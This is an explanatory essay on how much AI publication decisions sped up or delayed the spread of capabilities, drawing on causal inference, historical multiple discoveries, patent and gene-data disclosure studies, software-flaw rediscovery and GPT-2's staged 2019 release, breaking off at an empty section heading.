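# Estimating what a publication decision changed in the spread of AI capabilities

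## What it means for a release to change when something happens

A publication decision is an AI developer's choice about what to disclose about a new model, when, and to whom. One company posts a research paper but keeps the model on its own servers, another uploads the model for anyone to download, and a third tells nobody about its model for a year. These decisions can affect how soon other companies, universities, governments or criminals get the same capability. Researchers call this spread from the first developer to others "diffusion". Since about 2019, people have tried to estimate how many months particular publication decisions hastened or delayed it.

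Ben Cottier's early study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced how other groups came to build models like GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. It recorded who matched GPT-3 and how long they took. A reader responded that it would be more interesting to know how much sooner the other projects happened because GPT-3 was released, since that would show whether publishing or holding back makes any difference. Cottier replied that this was much harder to estimate because it requires reasoning about what would have happened without the release.

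### Lag and speed-up

The lag is the observed time between one actor reaching a capability and another reaching it, which anyone can calculate from good records. A reader who wants to know what a release changed needs the speed-up, which is how much earlier a later development happened than it would have without the release.

speed-up = counterfactual date − actual date

The counterfactual date is when the development would have happened if the decision had been different. Suppose Lab A publishes a new kind of model in month 0, and Lab B shows an equally good one in month 12. The 12-month lag is little help in estimating when Lab B would have shown its model if Lab A had decided differently.

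| What Lab B was doing | Lag | B's date without A's release | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no such plan until its staff read A's paper | 12 months | month 30 | 18 months |
| Had a slow project, and put more money into it after seeing A's results | 12 months | month 16 | 4 months |
| Was already building the model and took nothing from A | 12 months | month 12 | none |
| Was nearly done, then spent extra time adding something new because A had come first | 12 months | month 10 | −2 months |

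Nobody could tell which row is true from the lag alone. The speed-up can be longer than the lag, or negative. A very short lag does give some information, because large models take months to prepare and train. A rival that shows its own version three weeks after the release must have started before it.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they ask what a treatment did to one patient. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect on a single case *u* as the difference between two outcomes, *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*), where *t* is the treatment and *c* is the alternative. For a release, the outcome is a date, and the speed-up is this difference with the sign reversed, so that an earlier arrival gives a positive number. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". The counterfactual date is therefore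 not recorded anywhere, even in the labs' internal documents.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can test. The first is to assume that things would have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on credits the switch because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The second is to compare averages over many cases, some with the treatment and some without. GPT-3 came out only once, so estimates of its effect use the first method, usually by assuming that some earlier trend would have continued. The second method is possible only where a release reached some people but not others much like them.

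*Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (Greenland, 2005) describes what goes wrong when the assumption fails. In the case of dates, an analyst who substitutes another date for the counterfactual one gets an estimate that is off by the substitute date minus the true counterfactual date. For the second row of the table, an analyst who reads month 24 off a trend line when the true date is month 16 reports a speed-up of 12 months instead of 4. Epidemiologists call this kind of error confounding. Nobody can measure it directly, because its size depends on the counterfactual date, which nobody observed.

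### Which release, and compared with what

"Release" is a loose word. A developer can disclose any of these without the others:

- the existence of the model, and with it the news that the approach works;
- the results, meaning test scores and samples of what the model does;
- the method, meaning the design of the network and the training procedure;
- the settings, or hyperparameters, such as how strongly the network adjusts at each training step, which cost computing time to find;
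- the training code;
- the training data, or the tools for collecting and cleaning it;
- the weights, which are the trained parameters (a model has open weights if anyone can download and run them);
- hosted access, which lets people use the model on someone else's servers without getting a copy.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access to a system into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through the cloud or a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. That scale fits the last items on the list better than the first. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and many of its settings in the paper but did not release the weights or training code, so how open GPT-3 was depends on which part of it is considered.

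The items can also come out on different days. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends tracking four milestones for each model: the announcement, hosted access, the release of the weights, and when a particular actor puts the model to use. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced its model Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on July 16, 2026, then published the weights on July 27, a gap too short to matter much. But a fifth date, when the developer itself first had the capability, can be much earlier. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finished training its language model Gopher about a year before announcing it.

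That hidden date can make a reaction look like a technical advance. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, the American developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index of model performance. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), some commentators suspect that US laboratories keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor pulls ahead, though no public evidence confirms it. If they do, Kimi K3 may have led Anthropic to release Opus 5 sooner without advancing the company's underlying capability.

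A claim about an effect also has to name the alternative. In Greenland's example, smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. In the first row of the table, Lab B had no plan of its own and arrived in month 12. Suppose B would have arrived in month 30 if A had never published, in month 18 if A had published half a year later, and in month 14 if A had shown its results but kept the method private. A's actual decision then sped B up by 18, 6 or 2 months, and each figure is correct for its alternative. A company deciding whether to hold a paper back for half a year needs the 6-month figure, because the 18-month figure would badly exaggerate the effect of the delay.

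The alternative should also be something the developer could have done. Greenland objects to health statistics that estimate what would happen without a disease but don't specify how it would be removed. A heavy smoker with lung cancer might have lived much longer by never smoking, but if a new drug cured the cancer, the same person might soon die of a heart attack that smoking also caused. "A world without GPT-3" similarly doesn't specify why the model is missing. If OpenAI had never trained it, its staff would not have learned how to and could not have taken that knowledge to their next employers. If OpenAI had trained it but kept it secret, they would still have learned how, and rumours might have got out.

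### Whose date, and how close a match

One release can speed up different actors by different amounts, because they lack different things. Rethink Priorities judged that DeepMind and Google were held back because they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and that making them larger would pay off so predictably. For developers in general, the main obstacle was access to enough computing power, followed by engineering skill. If so, the news alone that GPT-3 worked could change plans at Google, while a volunteer group without chips could do little with it. Releasing the weights would help a small group much more than a large laboratory, because the small group could skip a training run that the laboratory could do itself.

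Even when a model's weights are released, not everyone who may download them can use the model. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) separates availability from accessibility, which depends on hardware and running costs, how easy the model is to operate, and how well it does what the user needs, such as handling a less common language. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means they were trained on R1's outputs. These gave some of R1's capability to people who could never have run the full model. Hosted access has limits too. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve the demand.

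The measured lag also depends on how we define "the same capability". Cottier treated a copy as equal to the original if its scores were within two percentage points on the tests run on both, and called the threshold somewhat arbitrary. OPT-175B, which Meta built in 2022 to reproduce GPT-3, barely met the threshold. Cottier later added a note that OPT-175B was very likely well below GPT-3 overall. A stricter rule gives a later date for the first open match and therefore a longer lag.

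### Other causes at work in the same months

While a rival is catching up, computing gets cheaper. The chips that Meta used for OPT-175B could do up to six times as much for the money as those OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so a project of that size was within more budgets in 2022 than in 2020, whatever OpenAI had published. Competitors also read the same earlier research. Four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers had published the scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow. A laboratory that scaled up in 2021 may have been acting on those.

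Knowledge also spreads without any publication decision. Staff change employers, and several of the people who built GPT-3 went on to found Anthropic. Information also gets out through leaks and rumours. A magazine article seems to have alluded to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or to early work on it, eleven months before the company announced it. Other developers also make their own releases, any of which might have prompted the same project.

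These causes would mostly have operated without the release. An analyst who forgets them places the counterfactual date too late and so overestimates the speed-up.

Publicity is harder to classify because its role depends on which decision is being studied. Interest in GPT-3 stayed low for weeks after the paper, then soared when early users of the hosted version showed it writing software. That excitement is part of the effect of opening hosted access, but it is a rival cause when estimating the effect of the paper. Cottier could not separate the paper's effect from that of the hype, or either of them from the effect of what insiders already knew.

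### Multiple discovery and overdetermination

Sometimes the rival cause is another team with the same result. In multiple discovery, two or more actors reach a result independently, partly from the same earlier work, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, discusses a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a discovery as an act that moves the arrival of information to an earlier time. On this view, if a second team would have published three months after the first, the first paper brought the information forward by three months, however brilliant it was.

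To find what an event changed, we imagine that it hadn't happened and ask what would be different. David Lewis built the best-known philosophical theory of causation on this idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts that he later revised it because of pre-emption, where a backup cause would produce the effect if the first one failed. Pre-emption is fairly harmless when we are estimating dates. If the backup would have produced the effect three months later, we can sensibly say that the first cause brought it forward by three months.

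A release's effect is harder to assess when two groups announce the same result at once. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture, a formula for the average cost of the cheapest way to match up two sets of items when the costs are random. On the same day, Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different proof. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that the two were independent, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that without either the world would have waited another ten years (pure speculation, as he admits). Under these assumptions, removing either paper alone would not have delayed the proof, so each paper's speed-up is zero, but removing both would have delayed it by ten years. This is called overdetermination, because each paper would have been enough without the other.

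Suppose two AI laboratories are about to post the same method in the same week. Each could truthfully say that holding back alone would change nothing, but an agreement that bound them both might still delay everyone else by years. The effect of one laboratory's decision to publish can therefore be very different from the effect of both laboratories publishing, and an estimate of the first is no guide to the second.

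In the opposite case, each release is useless without the other. Häggström's example is a hot dog and a bun, each worthless to him alone. Suppose a developer needs one laboratory's method and another's dataset, and could replace either in ten months, or both in the same ten months by working on them in parallel. Without the method, the dataset, or both, the developer would finish ten months later. Adding up the speed-ups from each release therefore gives twenty months, double the true total, whereas for the two proofs it gives zero.

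### Reading a 90% interval

Nobody can observe the counterfactual date, so careful estimators give a range with a probability attached. Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. This is a credible interval, meaning that Cottier thought it 90% likely that the true speed-up lay in that range. Cottier, like many authors, called it a "confidence interval", but in classical statistics that term refers to a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated samples, and the events of 2020 can't be sampled repeatedly. Where no systematic method was available, Cottier chose a range that would be acceptable as a bet.

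There is a one-in-ten chance that the true value lies outside the range of 1 to 18 months, so zero and two years both remain possible. The values inside the range are not all equally likely, and the best guess is much closer to 1 month than to 18. The range describes what one person knew, not how much GPT-3's effect varied between laboratories. Someone who had seen Google's internal plans could have given a much narrower range, or one centred elsewhere, without either person having reasoned badly.

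A weather forecaster can check 90% intervals against the temperatures that follow, about nine in ten of which should fall inside them. Someone estimating how much a release sped something up never learns the true figure, and can only practise on questions whose answers become known. An interval also depends on what the release is being compared with. If the comparison changes from a six-month delay to permanent secrecy, the estimator needs a new interval, which can't be obtained by widening the first.

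## What disclosure changed in earlier science, patents and computer security

Sociologists, economists and historians studied the effects of disclosure for decades before anyone asked about those effects in AI. The oldest evidence comes from counts of multiple discoveries, which are discoveries that two or more people made independently.

### How often a second discoverer was close behind

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They took the list as evidence that a discovery becomes likely once the knowledge it needs is in place, whoever is working at the time. Merton (1963) pointed out that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had independently noticed such cases over the previous century and a half.

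Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, and Elinor Barber studied in detail 264 cases in which more than one person made the same discovery. Two people made it in 179 cases, three people in 51, and four or more in 34. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases, and ten or more years apart in about a third. If the second discoverer knew nothing of the first, the gap between them is roughly how much the first discoverer sped up the discovery.

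The clearest cases are those in which the first discoverer told nobody. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English physicist and chemist, left many of his findings unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's point that other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. Cavendish had found the relation now called Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. We can see what happened under secrecy, but not how soon physicists would have used the law if Cavendish had published it. They might have done little with it before 1800, when the first battery gave them a steady current.

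Merton hypothesized from such cases that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones that only one person made are what need explaining. His explanation was that scientists who read the answer in a journal drop their own projects, often leaving no record that a second discovery was on its way. This makes a speed-up hard to estimate, because the sooner a result is published, the less evidence there is of how close the rivals were.

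The historian Derek de Solla Price offered a more modest model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples have nobody reaching for them, 368 have one person, 184 have two and 61 have three. Merton's cases fall off at a similar rate, from 179 pairs to 51 triples. If discovery worked like this, about four in ten of the discoveries that anyone made would have had a second discoverer. The model is crude because it treats all discoveries as equally hard and attractive. A capability that several rich laboratories are pursuing has many more people trying for it than the model's average of one person per apple.

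These counts depend on whether the discoverers were independent. Historians often credit oxygen to Carl Wilhelm Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier, but Priestley described his experiment to Lavoisier over dinner in Paris in October 1774, before Lavoisier worked out his own account of the gas. Counting all three as independent exaggerates how easily others would have made the discovery without Priestley. The economist Jacob Schmookler also objected that such lists put quite different devices under one name. Both problems recur with AI. Two laboratories that show similar models around the same time may have hired each other's staff, and somebody has to decide whether the models are similar enough to count as the same, as Cottier did for GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

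### Earlier publication of patents

Multiple discoveries show what happens to people who did not see the first result. To learn what disclosure does for people who do see it, economists look for natural experiments: events that changed disclosure for some people or inventions and not for similar ones. They usually analyse them by difference-in-differences, which means taking the change in the affected group and subtracting the change in the unaffected group over the same period:

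effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose patents under a new rule go from an average of 10 citations to 13, while patents outside it go from 8 to 9. The estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 citations. The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the rule they would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but analysts can check whether citations in the two groups changed by similar amounts before the rule.

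*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) applied this method to an American law. Before the law, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. For most applications filed from November 29, 2000, the office had to publish after 18 months. The European Patent Office had always done this, so the paper compared 316,563 American patents with European patents on the same inventions. This also ruled out better inventions as an explanation for the result.

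After the law, the American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, relative to their European twins. Their first few citations also came 25 to 29% sooner, counting from the date of application. American patents of the period waited about three years on average for a first citation, so the reduction was roughly nine or ten months. The law had brought publication forward by about two years, or about a year and a half according to Hegde and colleagues' 2023 journal version.

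Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, studied the same law's effect on biomedical licensing, in which one company pays to use another's invention. They found that deals came about 10 months sooner on average. If these figures are right, the law moved use forward by only about half as much as it moved disclosure.

The comparison works only if American inventors paid less attention to what the European office published than to what the American office published. If they had read all the European publications, they would have learned nothing new from publication under the American rule. Hegde and colleagues tested this with patents that had a twin in Japan, where the office publishes in Japanese. The wait for a first citation fell by 37% for these patents, against 20% in the matching comparison with Europe, which suggests that people do miss what foreign offices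 publish. Citations are still an imperfect sign of learning. An examiner can hardly cite a secret application, so part of the drop in waiting time may come from examiners being able to cite applications sooner, not from inventors learning from them sooner.

The rule also seems to have changed what inventors worked on. The most similar American patents became slightly less alike, while more distant ones became more alike, apparently because inventors used the new information both to avoid duplicating rivals and to borrow from less closely related work. An AI laboratory that reads about a competitor's model might also turn to something else, and then reach the competitor's capability later than if it hadn't known about the model.

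### Gene data under licence

Restrictions on use can slow research even when anyone may see the material. The public Human Genome Project posted its gene sequences online within a day. In 2001 its private competitor Celera disclosed a draft genome that included 1,682 genes the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but a company had to negotiate a licence before selling anything based on it. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

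Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although everyone knew that the wait would be short. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said that three of them "didn't want to wait for it."

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, examined what researchers had done with these genes by 2009. A Celera gene had an average of 1.2 publications linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes from the same year. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3.0% of Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. The licence did not cause all of this gap, because the public project had targeted medically important genes first and left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the shortfall in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene. Across several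 outcomes and methods, Williams estimated the reduction in later research and products at 20 to 30%.

A comparison among Celera's own genes is more convincing. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and Williams found no sign that it had sequenced the more valuable ones first. The main difference between the groups was therefore one extra year of restriction. The groups soon converged in new papers per year, but years later the genes sequenced in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a trait. Williams could not reject the hypothesis that the extra year of restriction had simply delayed research on these genes by a year. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the kind of speed-up that people want to estimate for AI, though failing to reject a one-year delay is weaker evidence than measuring one.

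Scientists may also have switched from Celera's genes to others, in which case total research fell by less than these figures indicate, or not at all. Celera's entry may have sped up the whole field, too. The public project had planned to finish by 2005, but it moved its target to 2003 after Celera formed in May 1998 with the aim of sequencing the genome within three years. Many observers credited the competition. Williams's estimate takes Celera's entry as given, so it leaves out this gain of up to two years.

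### Secrecy and isolation in wartime

Celera's competitors could see what it had, but a patent secrecy order hides the invention itself. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, forbidding the applicants to disclose inventions in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on November 30, 1945.

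*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares patents kept secret for a long time with patents kept secret briefly. Comparing secret patents with the rest would have been biased, because officials had picked important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent from the same field and year. An inventor who applied in 1940 or 1941 and received a secrecy order waited about two and a half years longer for a patent than others in the same field, while one who applied in 1945 waited hardly any longer.

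Relative to other patents of their field and year, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. This holds for firms outside the government's wartime research programme. For the programme's contractors, Gross found no detectable effect. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so disclosure to a chosen circle may have been enough to keep follow-on work going inside it. (Anthropic created a circle of this sort in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos.)

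Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Patents filed later than that cited both groups about equally, so Gross describes a "lost generation" of follow-on work and finds less evidence that the inventions were permanently forgotten. Catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont show a similar pattern. Almost no chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were not significantly rarer than terms from other patents.

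American patents did not list citations until 1947, so the earliest follow-on work is missing from the record. The secrecy orders delayed patent rights and sales as well as information. Some firms may have left a field because they could no longer profit from it, so rivals' lack of knowledge may explain only part of the effect.

The First World War cut off information more widely. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication; in 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, compared with citations to work from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way. The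 paper concluded that scientists mostly did not know about the new work, since anyone refusing to cite an enemy out of hostility would have stopped citing the older papers too.

They then compared scientists whose fields had relied on foreign research before the war with those whose fields had relied on research from their own country. In the United States, biochemists had relied heavily on leading foreign work, and biologists on leading American work. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Dependence on the top 1% of foreign research reduced output at least twice as much as dependence on the top 3%, and the most productive scientists' output fell the most. If AI research is similar, withholding one outstanding result could slow strong competitors more than withholding several ordinary ones.

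The authors tried to exclude the many other ways a world war disrupts science. They allowed for shocks to each field within each camp, checked more than 6,500 obituaries for unequal deaths, and repeated the analysis without chemists, who had worked most on weapons. But the war disrupted journals, conferences and personal contacts all at once. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The 30% is therefore the effect of losing nearly every channel of communication, a much larger loss than any single AI developer could cause by withholding a paper.

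### Why fewer papers do not give a date

Most of these studies measure how much follow-on work people did. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know when others will reach a capability, and converting a percentage change in follow-on work into months of delay requires further assumptions. Suppose researchers write 20% fewer papers on a gene over nine years. They may have started almost two years late and then worked at the normal pace, which would make every result about two years late. Or they may have started on time and worked at four-fifths of the normal pace, which would make a result due after four years one year late and a result due after eight years two years late.

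The gene and patent studies mostly count follow-on work, in which people built something further on a disclosed result. With GPT-3 or Mythos, the question is usually about imitation, meaning when somebody else will have an equivalent model. Withholding could delay imitation much less than it delays follow-on work, because a rival may get there independently, like Merton's second discoverers. It could also delay imitation more, if the developer withholds weights that few others can afford to reproduce.

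The sizes of the effects are therefore a poor guide to AI. Williams could compare thousands of genes, and Hegde and colleagues hundreds of thousands of patents, whereas a developer usually releases a leading model once, to nearly everyone at the same time. The differences between groups probably apply better to AI. Disclosure mattered most to people who had no other way to learn the same information, such as firms outside the wartime research programme, so a laboratory that hires its rivals' engineers has less to gain from those rivals' papers.

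### How much time did spies save the Soviet Union?

Historians have tried to estimate when the Soviet Union would have built an atomic bomb without espionage, though this is a single event with no comparison group. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. It was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described to Soviet intelligence while working on the American project. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy judged that Fuchs and other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), drew on Soviet documents and participants' recollections and estimated that the spying had saved one to two years.

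Soviet scientists also had their own design, which gives a clue to the counterfactual date. They tested it in September 1951, and it was lighter and more powerful than the copy. If they could have finished it by then without any help from spies, espionage saved at most about two years. The saving would be larger if stolen information also helped them produce the plutonium that both bombs needed.

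Materials may have mattered more than designs. The Soviet Union had little uranium at the end of the war, and its first plutonium production reactor started up only in June 1948. If the lack of plutonium was what delayed the bomb, having the design early saved little time. An AI developer that knows a method but lacks the chips to use it is in a similar position.

Soviet scientists also had sources other than spies. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, and a Soviet publisher soon printed 30,000 copies in Russian. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown that such a bomb worked. The historians' estimates therefore compare what happened with a world in which Soviet scientists had the report and the news but no information from spies, so they do not measure what complete secrecy would have achieved.

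### Rediscovery of software flaws

Computer security has better data on independent rediscovery. Someone who finds a flaw that would let an attacker break into a program can report it to the vendor, publish it or keep it secret. If they keep it secret, somebody else may find the same flaw. The rate at which this happens shows how long secrecy is likely to last.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and estimated that a second person independently finds 15 to 20% of flaws within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 flaws from a private collection kept for breaking into systems. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of these flaws.

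We can compare the figures by treating each as a steady hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it has not happened yet. The average wait for a second finder is then about 17 years at 5.7% a year, and four and a half to six years at 15 to 20% a year. A real rate is unlikely to stay constant for that long, because vendors rewrite their programs and researchers get better tools.

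The two teams studied different flaws and different searchers. Herr and colleagues used public records of widely used programs, where many people search the same code, often for cash rewards. They counted a rediscovery when several people had reported the same flaw. The owners of the private collection had reason to prefer flaws that others would overlook, and Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public. Their figure would not include a rediscovery that a foreign intelligence agency had kept secret. Duplicate reports also miss some rediscoveries, because researchers seldom report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed.

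Both studies date from 2017, before language models could search code well. Many people now run the same few models on the same programs, which probably makes rediscovery more common. AI capabilities themselves seem more like the browser flaws than the private collection, since several laboratories are openly looking for the same improvements.

A finder who reports a flaw privately has to decide how long to wait before publishing it. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this as a problem with two decision-makers. A public body sets a protected period, after which it will publish the flaw. The vendor then chooses when to release a patch, which is the update that repairs the flaw. Hurrying costs the vendor money, while waiting exposes users to attackers who find the flaw themselves, and exposes them to many more attackers after publication.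 In a simplified form, with *τ* for the day of the patch and *T* for the day of publication:

society's cost = *C*(*τ*) + *L*(*τ*, *T*)

vendor's cost = *C*(*τ*) + *λL*(*τ*, *T*)

Here *C* is the cost of making the patch, *L* is the harm to users, and *λ* is the share of that harm that the vendor bears, for example through lost customers. Because *λ* is usually less than one, a vendor left alone patches later than is best for society.

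Suppose delivering a patch by day *τ* costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by *τ*. Until the patch arrives, users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $4,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of their losses. Without a deadline, the vendor would patch on day 120. Patching on day 60 would cost it another $30,000 and save users $60,000, but the vendor would get only $15,000 of that saving. If the public body promises to publish on day 60, each day of delay after that costs the vendor $1,000 instead of $250, so it patches on day 60.

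In this example, 60 days is the best protected period. Publishing at once would not make the vendor patch sooner, and users would face the higher losses for all 60 days. A longer period would only let the vendor take longer. Arora, Telang and Xu found more generally that the public body should choose a shorter period than the vendor would like, and that the patch sometimes arrives exactly on the deadline. More frequent rediscovery strengthens the case for a short period, because secrecy then protects users less.

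The reasoning about rediscovery applies to AI models too, since delaying a release achieves less when others are about to reach the same capability. But the optimal delay for a software flaw depends on a patch that removes the danger for everyone who installs it, and no single patch can do this for a general capability such as writing persuasive text or finding flaws in other people's programs. A delay model for AI releases therefore has to specify what people will do with the extra time, such as repairing vulnerable software, and how much harm that would prevent.

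## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release and the question of who it slowed

OpenAI borrowed the idea of delayed disclosure from computer security when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a short prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to produce fake news, spam and abuse cheaply. It released the model's four sizes one at a time over nearly nine months.

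| Date in 2019 | Model released | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | A paper, and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training data; the two largest models, for selected partners only |
| August 20 | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing models privately |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

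(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of numbers are in circulation.)

In February OpenAI withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first called the plan a staged release in May. It wanted people to study each model before a larger one came out. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the largest model.

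The delay also had a symbolic purpose. Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and policy staff. It quotes a senior OpenAI employee who wanted to change publishing habits before the stakes were high. A delay could change those habits even if it slowed nobody down.

OpenAI never expected to be the only one with the capability for long. In February it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results, and said its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first. By May it believed that many actors could already train a model similar to the 355-million-parameter version, and it considered this when deciding to release that version. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it conceded that motivated actors could build such models without any release.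 By its own account, then, the delay mainly affected people who lacked the skill, money or motivation to train a model themselves.

### The copies that appeared first

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, started work on a similar model called Grover in April and published it in late May. Grover specialised in writing fake news articles, which the team wanted to study to learn how to detect them. Unlike OpenAI, the team published its training code, but at first it withheld the largest version of the model from the public. Researchers could get that version by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers, who told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching their names on Google.

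In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would release it on July 1 unless somebody persuaded him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it. He had never used a model of this type before. A Google programme that gives researchers free computing time lent him a large cluster of TPU chips for about a week, and he valued all the computing he used at around $43,000. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need".

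But Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. He had collected his own training data and guessed at some of the settings, and Zellers thought he had used too little data. Leahy also changed his mind about releasing the model. OpenAI's staff talked to him about disinformation but didn't fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless but that laboratories needed to be free to take their time over releases. Leahy agreed at once. In an addendum on the model's quality, he wrote that releasing even a weaker model would undermine this message.

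On August 22, two master's students at Brown University released the first full-size copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that neither student had worked on language models before. The students adapted Grover's code, kept most of its settings, and used the program OpenAI had released for converting text into the units its models process. On most tests of how well a model predicts text, their copy did slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than its second largest.

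The students valued the computing for a single training run of their copy at about $50,000. The whole project used $500,000 worth, again free from Google, because they trained ten models (the first turned out to be the best). Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that somebody willing to wait more than a month could make such a copy for under $10,000.

In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose the style and subject of the text. Grover's team then released its largest version, pointing out that similar models were already public.

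In August, NVIDIA, which makes the GPU chips that most AI developers use, announced a model called Megatron with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. It kept the weights private but published the code, which splits the training of a large model across many GPUs. Until then, according to Gokaslan, training a model of this size had been much easier on Google's chips, called TPUs. He told Shevlane that with NVIDIA's code, any high-school student who could pay for the computing could do it. That was one person's impression, and the code did not make the chips cheaper. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to publish the code, since people who used it would need GPUs. Google gained in a similar way when students published work done on its TPUs.

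Several other developers built models like GPT-2 and held them back. Hugging Face, which normally published its work openly, said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. If it had published a full-size copy then, the delay might have lasted three months instead of six. AI21 Labs in Israel also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the danger was exaggerated. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that worries about text generation also led Microsoft to keep a 17-billion-parameter model private in 2020. The employee's account is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's staff had an interest in believing that their example had worked and Shevlane could not get interviews with the people who built Microsoft's model.

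### How long the delay lasted

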